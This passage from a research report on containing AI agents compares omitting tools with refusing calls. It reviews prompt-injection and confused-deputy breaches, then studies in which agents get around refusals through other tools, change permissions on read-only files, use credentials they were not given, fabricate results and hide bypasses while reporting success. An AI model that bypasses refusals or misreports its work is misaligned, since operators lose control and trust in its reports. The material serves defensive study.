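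This is the clearest case here of injection leading to an actual breach, but injection explains only the first part of the attack. The attacker needed other weaknesses to get from a bug-sorting agent to an official release. The account is also second-hand.

In the largest case, attackers used ordinary requests, not hidden text. They asked Meta's AI support assistant, which helped recover Instagram accounts, for help with accounts that were not theirs and gave their own email addresses. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, says that the tool "functioned as intended". Because of a bug in separate code, the system did not check whether the address belonged to the account, so it sent password reset links to the attackers.

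The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected and dates the breach to 17 April, about six weeks before Meta discovered it on 31 May. Meta's letter describes its count for Nebraska as an upper bound, because some account owners may have made the resets themselves. Attackers briefly defaced accounts including the Obama White House's (Krebs, 2026). Two-factor authentication protected many users. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* says attackers could request resets for accounts that used it, but according to Meta, they could log in only to accounts that did not.

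Meta disabled the tool and cancelled the outstanding reset links on the day it discovered the attacks. It promised to repair the check before relaunching the tool.

By the definitions of Siu and colleagues, this was a confused deputy and not indirect injection, because the attackers spoke to the assistant directly and the system used authority over accounts that they had no right to change. Willison (2026), in *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, agrees that it hardly counts as injection. Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* suggests that nobody noticed the missing check because many companies never wrote such checks as software. They expected support workers to notice suspicious requests, and the agent took over that work without the workers' judgement. Human judgement was never a very strong protection, though. A threat researcher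 quoted by Krebs points out that attackers also talk human support staff into granting access.

### Where omission or denial would have helped

The table lists limits that would probably have stopped each attack. Where a cell names a source, the judgement is that source's. The other cells are this report's own untested analysis.

| Case | Omission | Denial |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | The chat window cannot load outside content | A check refuses every outside address, including those reached through approved services |
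| GitHub | The token covers only the repository the task needs (Invariant Labs) | A rule refuses calls to a second repository in the same session (Invariant Labs) |
| Copilot Studio | An agent that reads public forms cannot reach other customers' records | A person approves each outgoing email |
| Cline | The bug-sorting agent cannot install software | A rule refuses packages from unapproved sources |
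| Meta | The support assistant cannot start an account takeover in one step (Willison) | The system checks that the requester owns the account (Stack Overflow) |

Omission and denial could each have blocked every attack path, but the more practical choice differed between the two cases. Cline's bug-sorting agent presumably had little need to install anything, so it would have lost almost nothing if that ability had been omitted. Meta built its assistant to help people who were locked out, and without any power over account recovery it would have had to send them elsewhere. Denial would have been more practical there, because the missing check only had to compare two email addresses.

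Copilot Studio is a harder case because limiting the agent's emails to approved recipients does not stop an attacker if the agent's job is to reply to whoever filled in the form. The attacker can fill in the form and become an approved recipient. It is better to limit what the agent can read, so that a reply to one customer cannot include another customer's data. The same applies to GitHub, where the agent had a legitimate reason to write to the public repository and the mistake was to let it read the private ones in the same session.

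EchoLeak shows how easily a builder can misjudge which capabilities have been omitted. Someone who reviewed only Copilot's tools might reasonably have concluded that it could not send data out. Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping outside email separate from internal documents in the model's input, which they say could have blocked the attack. They suggest labeling the outside text and instructing the model not to obey it. That would make injection harder, but the model could still obey the text. A host that withheld outside emails whenever an answer drew on internal files would set a firmer limit, though Copilot could then no longer compare a customer's message with a contract.

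### What disclosed cases leave out

Published incidents do not show how common injection is, because researchers with something to sell have little reason to report the products they failed to break, and readers cannot tell how many were tested. Aim Labs and Invariant Labs both disclose their findings in articles that also advertise their products for protecting agents. The flaws they found are still real, and vendors confirmed or responded to them.

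Vendors also decide much of what becomes public. CSO Online (2026) reports that one of Capsule's two findings received a CVE identifier, while the other, described as critical, did not. According to SC Media, Capsule called it highly unusual for a prompt injection in an agent platform to receive one. A count of CVEs would therefore miss many injection flaws. When a vendor repairs its own servers, as Microsoft did after EchoLeak, customers have nothing to install and may have no way to examine what happened. Microsoft's statement that nobody was affected therefore depends on its own records.

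The Meta case is better documented partly because the company notified state authorities, which published a date and a count. The injection cases have no comparable record, so comparing reported victims would suggest that missing authorization checks do more harm than injection. They may, but the difference may also arise because password resets are much easier to count than documents leaked through a chat window.

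Public incident reports also mainly cover gates that failed or were missing, because a gate that stops an attack rarely makes the news. A company's own logs can correct some of this bias. David C recommends recording failed tool calls, because attackers usually have to refine an attack and their early attempts may show up as failures. Denial produces such a record whenever the gate refuses a call. With omission, an agent with no payment tool may never request a payment, so the company may not learn that someone tried to make the agent pay.

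## What agents do when a call is refused or a tool is missing

A refused call does not end the agent's task, because the model still chooses what to do next. Suppose the employee asks the office assistant to pay a supplier, and either the gate refuses the payment or the host offers no payment tool. The assistant could respond in several ways:

- Stop and report: it tells the employee that it could not pay, and why.
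- Ask: it requests approval or further instructions.
- Retry: it sends the same call again.
- Switch: it uses another tool on its menu that can also cause a payment.
- Build a substitute: it uses a general tool, such as a shell, to get the same effect.
- Invent: it calls a payment tool that does not exist, or reports a payment that never happened.

Stopping and asking both keep the limit intact and let the employee know that the task is unfinished. Retrying helps after a temporary fault and does little harm after a refusal, as long as the gate keeps refusing the call. Switching tools or building a substitute can defeat the limit if the builder has left another way to perform the blocked action. Inventing a result doesn't defeat any limit, but the employee may wrongly believe that the supplier has been paid.

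### Whether a workaround counts as success

Benchmarks differ on whether an agent should pass if it works around a missing tool. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents know when not to act, includes tasks that the available tools cannot achieve. The agent passes if it says so, and fails if it uses a workaround or claims to have finished. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, includes a test in which a required tool is missing, but its instructions to the grading model count "a valid workaround using available tools" as correct. Under both, an agent fails if it pretends to have a tool it lacks.

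Whether an agent should work around a missing tool depends on why the tool is missing. A workaround is helpful if the builder forgot the tool, but it undermines the containment if the builder left the tool out to restrict the agent. The tool's absence doesn't indicate which case applies, whereas a refusal can include a message that a policy forbids the action.

### Refusals compared with faults

*From Denial to Detour* (Lian, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Hiroshima University, tested whether agents respond to that difference. It used 43 scenarios about files, email, payments, cloud services, code and personal records. In each, the agent's first tool call fails, and one other tool could produce the same effect. The failure message says that the host's policy forbids the action, reports a technical fault, or gives no reason. Switching to the other tool is the right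 response to a fault, but after a refusal it produces an effect that the host has just forbidden.

The table shows the share of runs in which each model produced the effect through the other tool. It covers the 35 scenarios with ordinary requests. Nothing in these runs pointed the model towards the other tool.

| Model | After a refusal | After a fault | After a failure with no reason |
|---|---|---|---|
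| Kimi K2.6 | 30% | 67% | 66% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 29% | 38% | 38% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 22% | 50% | 49% |
| GPT-6-luna | 19% | 53% | 55% |
| Kimi K3 | 18% | 55% | 50% |
| GPT-5-nano | 15% | 65% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-flash | 6% | 27% | 27% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 4% | 21% | 30% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 3% | 17% | 21% |

Every model switched less often after a refusal, so the wording of the refusal had some effect. But the models treated an unexplained failure much like a fault, which suggests they carry on unless told not to. An unexplained error is therefore a poor way to enforce a policy if another route is open.

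The models were no more careful when the stakes were high. In the 24 scenarios that Lian and colleagues rated high-risk, such as exporting all customer records, 20% of runs across all nine models reached the refused effect. When the researchers removed the other tool, no model reached the effect in any scenario. The design guaranteed this result, because nothing else in the scenario could produce the effect.

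All nine models were low-cost, and three ran with reasoning switched off. The tools were simulated, and in the main runs the researchers had scripted the conversation up to the failure. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often a company's own agent would get around a refusal. The comparison between refusals and faults is still sound, because everything else stayed the same.

In a smaller test with real software, the user asked the agent to put a customer list into a folder that an outside vendor collects every night. The host's policy forbade this, but its rule covered only one of the tools that could do it. In 21 of 40 runs, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-6-luna used a tool outside the rule from the start, so they never received a refusal. In the nine runs where they received a refusal, neither model put the file in the folder. The rule was incomplete, like the early versions of Roy's deny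 list, and the agents were not evading it in those 21 runs.

### What the host can change

Software developers often add advice to error messages, such as the name of another tool to try. When a refusal message included such advice, seven of the nine models achieved the refused effect in 46% to 100% of runs. Lian and colleagues collected 403 different refusal messages from public policy files for Gemini CLI, and at least 62 suggested another way for the agent to continue. Most of this advice was harmless, but some accompanied refusals made for security reasons.

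The researchers then tested several remedies on four of the models. A good remedy must stop the agent after a refusal but let it recover after a fault. In the tests shown in the table, every failure message contained advice unless the remedy removed it.

| What the host does | High-risk refusals bypassed | Faults recovered from |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63% | 83% |
| Removes the advice from all failure messages | 18% | 34% |
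| Removes the advice from refusals only | 18% | 82% |
| Labels the refusal and explains the label in the prompt | 44% | 77% |
| Adds a prompt rule against reaching a refused result another way | 39% | 71% |
| Has a second model review every later call | 7% | 9% |
| Remembers each refused effect and blocks it | 0% | 81% |
| Removes advice from refusals and remembers refused effects | 0% | 82% |

Removing the advice from refusals takes almost no work, because the host can already distinguish its own refusals from faults it passes on. The remaining 18% is roughly how often these models find the other tool on their own. The second model, GPT-4o-mini, stopped most bypasses but also blocked nearly all legitimate recoveries. A stronger reviewer might do better, but it would still have to rely on the same text as the agent.

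With a memory of refused effects, the host blocked every later call that would produce the same effect, which reduced the bypass rate to zero. It never blocked a call after a fault. However, the researchers had written a test for each scenario that recognised the effect exactly. In ordinary use, a host that has refused a payment would need to recognise every other call that leads to one, including a message to a bookkeeping program that pays invoices automatically. Removing the advice as well helps, because the host then had to block a later call after only 15% of refusals instead of 61%.

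In the test with real software, a rule that covered every tool able to write to the vendor's folder kept the file out in all 60 runs. The agents still tried other tools, but the host refused those calls too.

### Coding agents and blocked actions

Another study from November 2026, *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026), found far fewer attempts. It tested whether a one-page file of rules in a code repository controls the agents that read it. Three coding agents, with their makers' permission prompts switched off, faced four kinds of boundary: a service that refused a request, a destructive shortcut, an injected instruction and an invented software package. For the first three, a gate stood between the agent and a mock service.

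The agents tried to cross a boundary in 5 of 90 steps behind the gate, and the gate blocked every request. They made three of these attempts without the rules file and two with it. OpenCode, an open-source agent, made all five while running a DeepSeek model. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6.1 Sol made none.

Only some of the 90 steps involved refusals. In 30 steps, the boundary was an injected instruction, and three of the five attempts to cross a boundary happened there. In another 30, the service refused the agent's request, but a documented older route, marked "do not use", would have completed the job. One agent tried that route, and all 30 runs ended with the agent reporting the refusal. In the last 30, the agent's credential had expired or belonged to the wrong environment. Agents asked a person before taking the destructive action in 19 of these runs, and one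 tried the forbidden request.

OpenCode behaved differently in that last group. In all five runs without the rules file, it used a broader credential that it had found in the repository. With a rule against using credentials it had not been given, no such use reached the service, although the gate had to block one attempt. Five runs are too few to show that the rule caused the change.

Dhuri reports several errors in the study. Dhuri planned to run the agents with and without the gate, but a scripting mistake turned the gate on at these three boundaries both in the runs with the rules file and in those with no file. As a result, nobody can tell how many attempts would have succeeded, or whether the file changes what agents do when no gate stops them. In a third version, with a neutral file and no gate, the forbidden request reached the mock service in 7 of 45 runs. In three OpenCode runs,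 the agent also listed the machine's running processes, and in at least one of these it could tell that a gate was active. The agents had access to four companies' API keys by mistake, though none used another company's key.

Claude Code and Codex CLI met a refused request or unusable credential in 40 gated steps and never tried to cross the boundary, but 40 steps are too few to rule out occasional attempts. If the agents tried in 7% of such steps, a run of 40 without an attempt would still happen about one time in twenty. Each step ran only once, on a small set of similar repositories, so the real uncertainty is larger.

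### The same block as a fault and as a rule

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, studied agents that go beyond what the user asked for. They took the openings of 100 real coding sessions and had another model continue each one, playing both the user and the tools. This makes the test harder for an agent to recognise. In 900 audits, no agent asserted that it was being evaluated, and five expressed some suspicion.

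In one scenario, the agent has to edit a file, but the edit fails because the file is read-only. Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro each acted to bypass the protection in 87 to 94 of 100 audits. The researchers then repeated the test with a project rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro no longer acted to bypass the protection in any audit, while Kimi K3 still did so in 13 of 100 audits.

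These results fit those of Lian and colleagues. A bare technical error looks like a fault to repair, and coding agents often have good reason to repair faults. Agents mostly stop trying to get around a block once they know it is deliberate. A sandbox that returns only "permission denied" may therefore provoke attempts that a one-line explanation would prevent.

The explanation does not make the limit binding, as Kimi K3's 13 cases show. Such rates also transfer poorly between tests. Kimi K3's rate after a refusal was in the middle of the range in the Hiroshima-led study, yet Kimi K3 was the only one of these three models to break the written rule.

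A second scenario tested whether an agent would use someone else's authority. The service rejected the agent's own credential, but a colleague's valid credential was in a nearby file. The agents used the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 of 100 audits. In some runs the agent never found it, so the rate among runs where the agent did must be higher.

One small DeepSeek model, V4 Flash, both played the user and judged the results, and one of the tested models came from the same family. A person checked ten of the judge's verdicts on the locked file and agreed with all eight that could be settled from the transcript. The high rates are probably real, but a model produced the tool results, not an actual file system.

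### Failing tools and broader powers

Failures can also lead an agent to choose tools with more authority than the task needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) introduced ToolPrivBench, a benchmark for this behavior. Each task comes with three ordinary tools and three with broader powers. For example, an ordinary tool edits an employee's record through the normal process, while a broader one writes directly to the database. Human reviewers discarded tasks that the ordinary tools could not complete.

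*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) reports results for eight models on all 544 tasks. In the main version, each ordinary tool fails on its first call with a temporary error and works on the second. Without these failures, the small models Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B used a broader tool in 8.1% and 6.1% of tasks. With them, they used one before trying all the ordinary tools in 56.6% and 63.4%. A third small model, Llama-3.1-8B, did so in 12.9% of tasks in both versions.

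The researchers tested the five larger models only with failures, so the table does not show how much the failures changed their behaviour. "Guidance" means an instruction to use the least privilege needed and a label on each tool stating its privilege level.

| Model | Used a broader tool | With guidance | Finished without one | With guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.3% | 57.0% | 5.5% | 30.7% |
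| Qwen3.5-397B | 77.2% | 39.3% | 18.8% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 62.9% | 51.3% | 3.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.0% | 2.4% | 50.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.9% | 3.3% | 11.9% | 20.0% |

The agents never needed a broader tool, because calling an ordinary one a second time would have worked. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used broader tools least often, but it also finished few tasks. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the failure, often adding that it had deliberately avoided the broader tools. Stopping is safe after a refusal but unhelpful after a temporary error.

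The labels alone mostly changed the order in which the models tried their tools. In most cases where four of the eight models had used broader tools early, they now waited until every ordinary tool had failed once. The instruction did more than the labels to make models retry, though retrying was partly what they were instructed to do.

These were faults, and the host permitted every tool, so no agent broke a policy. The result still matters for omission, because a builder who removes the narrow tool for a job but leaves a broad one that can also do it may increase the authority that the agent uses. For example, an assistant without a tool for correcting one invoice might use one that can edit the whole accounts database.

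### When a tool disappears

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) compared a missing tool with other kinds of failure. Six models worked through 24 multi-step tasks in simulated environments such as a file system and a travel booking service. In each faulty run, a tool call timed out, a tool disappeared, a parameter was renamed, or a tool returned a plausible but wrong value.

Kraishan counted a run as recovered if the environment ended in the same state as in a separate fault-free run of the same model. Models vary from run to run, so even two fault-free runs matched only 63.3% of the time.

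| Fault | Runs that recovered | Runs in which the agent noticed a problem |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 26.8% |
| Timeout | 59.6% | 91.6% |
| Missing tool | 39.9% | 91.2% |
| Renamed parameter | 59.2% | 91.2% |
| Wrong value | 60.4% | 58.8% |

Only the missing tool clearly reduced how often agents recovered. They noticed it about as often as a timeout, so the difference lies in what they could do next. Kraishan's explanation is that retrying cannot restore a missing tool. The paper also states that later calls behave normally, so it is unclear whether the tool stayed unavailable for the rest of the task.

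The lower rate is partly good news for containment, because agents often failed to replace the missing tool. But they still reached the usual end state in two of every five runs, even though each missing tool came from the task's reference solution. The models were older or smaller, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, and stronger models might find more substitutes. The test also differs from ordinary omission because the agent had already seen the tool listed as available. An agent that never saw the tool might plan differently from the start.

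In three pairs of related models, the version that reasons at length before acting was 10.4 percentage points more likely to change its next action after a fault. However, it noticed the fault less often and recovered no more often.

### Invented tools

A model can also respond to a missing tool by calling one that doesn't exist. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) tests this with questions that need a tool, such as the current time in a given place. The model receives either no tools or only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The paper argues that training models to reason better makes them invent tools more often. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) cites public bug reports about calls to tools that the host never registered, and notes that the name often belongs to a related tool from a similar library.

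How often invalid calls reach the host depends on how the model sends them. Iyer (2026), in *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents*, gave ten models prompts designed to provoke invalid calls. The models named non-existent tools 34 times when they wrote their calls as free text in a set format, but only 3 times when they used an interface that restricts them to the listed tools and arguments. The two weakest models made all three of those calls. Claude Opus 4.8's only errors were values of the wrong type in the free-text format. The counts come from prompts meant to cause errors, so they don't measure how often models make these errors in normal work.

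A call to a non-existent tool does no direct harm if the host checks each name against the list of currently available tools, but it can waste the agent's remaining steps. In tests by Parkinson and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B made such calls in 96 of 544 tasks, and in 296 when the tools had privilege labels. Each of these calls ended the run. The labels therefore seemed to make Llama safer, partly because more of its runs ended before it finished the task.

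### Invented results

A false report is harder to catch than a false call, because the host has no call to reject. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) uses the term "execution hallucination" for an agent's claim to have completed a step it never performed. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tests for this in 200 simple tasks with obstacles such as broken or missing tools. In its main example, an agent cannot download a file, so it makes one up, saves it and tells the user that the download succeeded.

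Clear refusals seem to reduce such inventions. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested four agents on 30 tasks with real files and databases. The agents ran on two Llama models, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The table shows how their runs ended after four of the nine kinds of fault.

| Fault | Correct answer | Invented or wrong answer | Honest failure |
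|---|---|---|---|
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Not found | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Only part of the data returned | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |

The agents were most likely to give a wrong answer when the tool returned part of the data without an error. To check that the content of the result was responsible, the researchers kept the tool and the moment of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned. The agents gave wrong answers in 35.2% of runs with partial data and 16.0% of runs with an explicit denial.

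Many of the wrong answers that agents gave after receiving partial data were honest mistakes. For example, one agent received half of the sales records, added them up, and reported the sum as the total. "Fabrication" is a strong word for that, although the user is just as misinformed. An instruction to report unavailable data and never make up a value reduced the fabrication rate after a denied permission from about 15% to 6%. The instruction did not help with partial data, presumably because the agents had not noticed that anything was missing.

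Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, found an even sharper contrast in one 2025 model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model had to look up a value with a tool that never returned anything usable. When the tool reported an error, the model never gave a dishonest answer under the main prompt. When the tool reported success but replaced the value with the word "redacted", 45.3% of answers were dishonest by the study's definition. That definition includes making up a number or a false reason for declining, but also repeating the redacted text as though it were the value, which would mislead few people.

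This finding applies to omission because redaction is a common way to withhold data from an agent. A host that silently removes the supplier's account number and marks the lookup as successful encourages the model to make one up. The host could instead withhold the number and tell the model that it has done so. Sethi and colleagues also found that asking the model to state, before answering, whether retrieval had succeeded cut dishonest answers across all failure types from 14.1% to 0.87%.

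An agent that gets around a refusal may also hide that it did so. In nine runs of the test with the vendor's folder, GPT-4o-mini reached the forbidden result after a refusal that included advice. Each time, it told the user that the job had succeeded and did not mention the refusal. The employee would have to compare the agent's report with the host's log to discover what had happened.

### What is known about frontier models

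Most of these experiments used cheap, small or old models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes Sol as the flagship, Terra as a cheaper option, and Luna as the fastest and most cost-efficient of the three. The Hiroshima-led study tested Luna, and Lim and Neo tested Terra.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that OpenAI examined real coding tasks from its own employees. In about 0.25% of them, Sol overstepped in a way that OpenAI judged most users would neither expect nor accept. The rate was much higher than for GPT-5.5. OpenAI attributes the behaviour partly to the model's "overeagerness to complete the task".

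The figure covers every kind of overstepping, including uploading sensitive data to unapproved services and making up research results. Most of the tasks presumably never met a refusal or a missing tool, so the rate among those that did is probably higher. At 0.25%, a company whose agents run thousands of tasks a day would also see several cases daily.

Other developers describe similar behaviour but give no comparable rate. Lim and Neo quote Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, which reports "rare instances of attempts to circumvent restrictions" in pursuit of a user's goal. They also quote Moonshot's description of Kimi K3 as excessively proactive when it encounters minor problems or unclear instructions. In one of OpenAI's cases, a user asked GPT-5.6 Sol only to keep a job running, and the model moved access tokens to another machine to restart it. Because these companies can watch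 their own models at work, their reports may include behaviour that short tests miss, but outsiders cannot check how complete the reports are.

Together with the 60 gated steps in which Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol made no attempt, this suggests that strong models usually stop when a message clearly states that the action is forbidden. The evidence does not support a precise rate, and it is of little use for predicting how models respond to unexplained blocks, where even GPT-5.6 Terra nearly always got round the read-only file. None of these studies tests a frontier model on the same task both with the tool missing and with the tool refused, so there is no direct evidence on whether omission or denial leads to more workarounds.

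### One missing tool or no route at all

How an agent reacts matters much less for containment if it has no route to the effect. In a fault test by Kaynar and colleagues, the operating system denied the agent access to a file in 24 tasks. The test normally prevented agents from changing the file's permissions, and DeepSeek-V4 answered correctly in 9.7% of runs. When the researchers let agents change the permissions and so remove the block themselves, it answered correctly in 81.9%, although the error message was the same.

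Kaynar and colleagues count this as successful recovery, which is fair when the block is a fault. If the block had been a deliberate limit, it would have failed in most runs. With the same freedom, Llama-3.1-8B rose only from 0% to 4.2%. A builder who tested the limit only with the Llama model might have concluded that it worked, then seen it fail after upgrading to a stronger model.

Removing `pay_invoice` from the office assistant's menu could create the same false confidence if the assistant still has a shell and can read a bank token. It could then make the payment another way if the model looks for that route and is skilled enough to use it. If the builder has closed every route, even a persistent model can't make the payment. It can still falsely tell the employee that the supplier has been paid, so the employee should check the bank's record rather than rely on the assistant's report.

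## What each design costs in finished work, money and attention

If the builder blocks all access to the bank, the assistant cannot pay genuine invoices either, and it may run up a large bill looking for a way to pay them. Requiring the employee to approve every payment at a gate takes up the employee's time instead.

### Twelve coding agents on a locked-down machine

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured how much work coding agents lose under security limits that companies commonly impose. Their benchmark, Boundary-Bench, runs 89 command-line tasks from an existing test, Terminal-Bench, at three policy levels:

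- Open: the agent has administrator rights, can write to any directory and can reach the whole internet.
- Ordinary user: the agent loses its administrator rights.
- Strict: the agent can also write only to a workspace and a few temporary directories, and can reach only about 205 approved domains.

They tested twelve pairs of a model and a host, with three trials of each task at each level. At the strict level, every pair finished fewer tasks and spent more money. Success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and costs rose by 16.0% to 167.3%. The table shows five of the pairs, with the cost of one pass through all 89 tasks.

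| Model and host | Finished, open | Finished, ordinary user | Finished, strict | Cost, open | Cost, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 83.9% | 72.3% | 74.2% | $45.59 | $58.88 |
| Grok 4.5, Grok Build | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% | $46.20 | $123.49 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 77.5% | 68.2% | 65.2% | $215.26 | $290.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 73.4% | 60.3% | 55.1% | $113.89 | $138.21 |
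| GPT-5.6 Luna, Codex | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% | $13.28 | $15.41 |

Removing administrator rights, the mildest restriction, accounted for most of the drop in success. Averaged over the twelve pairs, the success rate fell from 73.7% to 61.4% when the agents lost those rights, and the remaining limits lowered it to 59.4%.

The strict level made seven of the tasks impossible. Six require the agent to write to a directory that is now read-only, and one needs a file from a website that is not on the list. (In 13 trials, agents passed that last task anyway by submitting the right number, which they may have memorised.) The other 82 remained solvable. The benchmark's own solution still worked for 50, and Davidovich and colleagues wrote new solutions for the other 32. On these 82 tasks, the loss ranged from 2.4 to 13.5 points.

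The limits resemble omission because the agent's account has no right to change system files and no gate can grant an exception. They also resemble denial because the agent still has a shell and learns what is missing only when an operation fails. The network limit combines the two designs, like the one in Anthropic's sandbox. Nobody told the agents about these limits, and they received ordinary system errors that did not mention a policy.

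The agents mostly reacted as they do to faults. On the 82 solvable tasks, early stops rose only from 2.4% to 2.7% of runs, while timeouts rose from 12.0% to 16.4% and wrong solutions from 12.8% to 15.5%. Davidovich and colleagues also ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times on each of two tasks at the strict level and read every run. Its median cost roughly tripled on both tasks. Its success rate held steady on one and fell from 90% to 29% on the other. Nearly all the extra cost came from building workarounds, such as compiling a set of tools from source.

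### The cost of a finished task

Success and cost can be combined by dividing the cost of one pass by the number of tasks finished. For the two most successful pairs:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 45.59 / (89 × 0.839) = $0.61 | 46.20 / (89 × 0.820) = $0.63 |
| Strict | 58.88 / (89 × 0.742) = $0.89 | 123.49 / (89 × 0.749) = $1.85 |

On an open machine, the two models cost almost the same. Under the strict policy, they finish about the same share of tasks, but Grok 4.5 costs twice as much per task as the other model. A company choosing between them from ordinary benchmark scores would not see this difference.

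Much of Grok's extra spending went on tasks it could not finish. The cost per pass of the seven impossible tasks rose from $1.28 on the open machine to $47.85 under the strict policy for Grok, and from $3.94 to $7.21 for Sol. Without those tasks, the cost per finished task under the strict policy would be $0.79 for Sol and $1.16 for Grok. A builder could therefore save a lot by identifying the jobs that the limits rule out and not assigning them.

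Blocked actions were just as uneven. Davidovich and colleagues found at least one in 675 of the 2,051 strict trials with complete records. Of the 5,800 blocked actions, 90.5% were network requests. Trials that hit the network limit averaged 10.5 blocked requests, and about 62% of all blocked requests went to a destination that the proxy had already refused in the same trial. Some of these repeat requests were probably automatic retries by package installers, not decisions by the model. Five tasks produced more than half of the blocked actions, and 14 of the 88 tasks with usable records produced none.

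These results all come from one set of coding tasks with three trials each, so small differences between agents mean little. Boundary-Bench measures the downsides of the limits but not how many attacks they would stop.

### Predicting what a task will need

Under omission, the builder has to decide in advance which powers the agent will need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives the example of an agent that needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one code repository. The user's next task, fixing a failing build, requires permission to write code, and the one after that may involve another repository. If the builder grants enough permissions for all three tasks, the agent has more than it needs for the first.

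Boundary-Bench's list of approved domains shows how hard it is to predict which ones tasks will need. The official solutions to its tasks use 30 outside domains, but the list, adapted from one that Anthropic uses for coding agents, contained only 9 of them. Only one task became impossible as a result, because agents could usually get equivalent files from an approved domain, though they had to find them first.

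Running known solutions under a policy is an easy way to predict which tasks will suffer. The 32 tasks whose official solutions broke under the strict policy accounted for 83.5% of the added failures among solvable tasks. The success rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5% on those tasks and from 73.8% to 71.8% on the other 50. A company with records of past jobs could replay them under the planned limits before giving any work to an agent.

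The builder then has to supply narrower tools. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists five places to narrow authority: which tools are visible, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, which arguments the tool accepts, how much data it returns, and what a sub-agent receives. Other software may need changes too. For example, five of Boundary-Bench's automatic checks looked for results only where an administrator would have put them. After Davidovich and colleagues corrected one of these checks, the strict success rate on its task rose from 0% to 80.6%.

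Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring. Omission also produces approval requests, because the agent has to ask for anything the builder left out, as it does in the sandbox that Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* says that decisions on such requests rarely take into account how much access the agent already has or how often it has asked.

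### Changing the menu in the middle of a task

A host could avoid some of this prediction by adding and removing tools as the task proceeds, but this interferes with prompt caching. The company that runs the model can store its processing of the conversation so far and reuse it at the next step if the new request starts with exactly the same text. Tool definitions usually come near the start, so changing them invalidates the entire cache, according to Anthropic's *Tool use with prompt caching*.

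Anthropic's listed prices for Claude Fable 5 are $1 per million tokens read from the cache and $12.50 per million tokens written to it for five minutes of storage. If the office assistant's conversation has reached 100,000 tokens, reading it from the cache for the next step costs about $0.10. Removing `pay_invoice` from the menu first would raise that to about $1.25, because the conversation would have to be written to the cache again. One such change adds little to the bill, but a menu chosen separately for each step could incur this cost many times in a task.

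Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Break the Cache*, tested caching on agents that answer research questions by searching the web. With the best setting for each of four models, caching cut costs by 41% to 80% and the wait for the first token by 6% to 31%. They did not test changing menus, but the figures indicate how much a host could lose if such changes broke the cache. *Tool Attention Is All You Need* (2026) reports a simulated 30-turn session in which the cache hit rate was 84% when the early part of the prompt stayed fixed and 22% when each update to the tool list invalidated the cache.

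*Context Engineering for AI Agents* (Ji, 2025) advises against adding or removing tools mid-task, based on experience building the agent Manus. Such changes lose the cache, and Ji found that models sometimes made invalid calls when earlier steps mentioned tools that no longer had definitions. Manus therefore keeps every definition in place and prevents the model from generating the names of tools it is not currently allowed to use.

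Claude Code does something similar when a user denies a whole tool mid-session. According to Anthropic, on supported models it leaves the tool's definition in the request by default and blocks the calls. Without tool search, the feature that makes this possible, Claude Code deletes the definition and loses the cache. Rules that block only some uses of a tool never affect the cache. Tool search also lets a host add tools without losing the cache, because their definitions go at the end of the conversation.

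Leaving a tool in place and blocking it is denial under the strict definition, so caching gives builders a financial reason to prefer denial at the menu layer. Caching gives them no such reason at lower layers, where a host can delete a bank token or close a network route without changing the prompt.

### Retries, rules and false refusals

Under denial, an agent can waste steps on calls that the gate keeps blocking. In tests of *LEANGUARD* (2026), a system of formally verified guardrails, the small model Qwen3.5-2B made 271 blocked calls while attempting 141 distinct actions. When the refusal messages included what was missing, it made 144 blocked calls for 104 actions. Across all five models, these explanations reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719. The share of tasks completed rose only from 68.9% to 70.9%, which could be due to chance.

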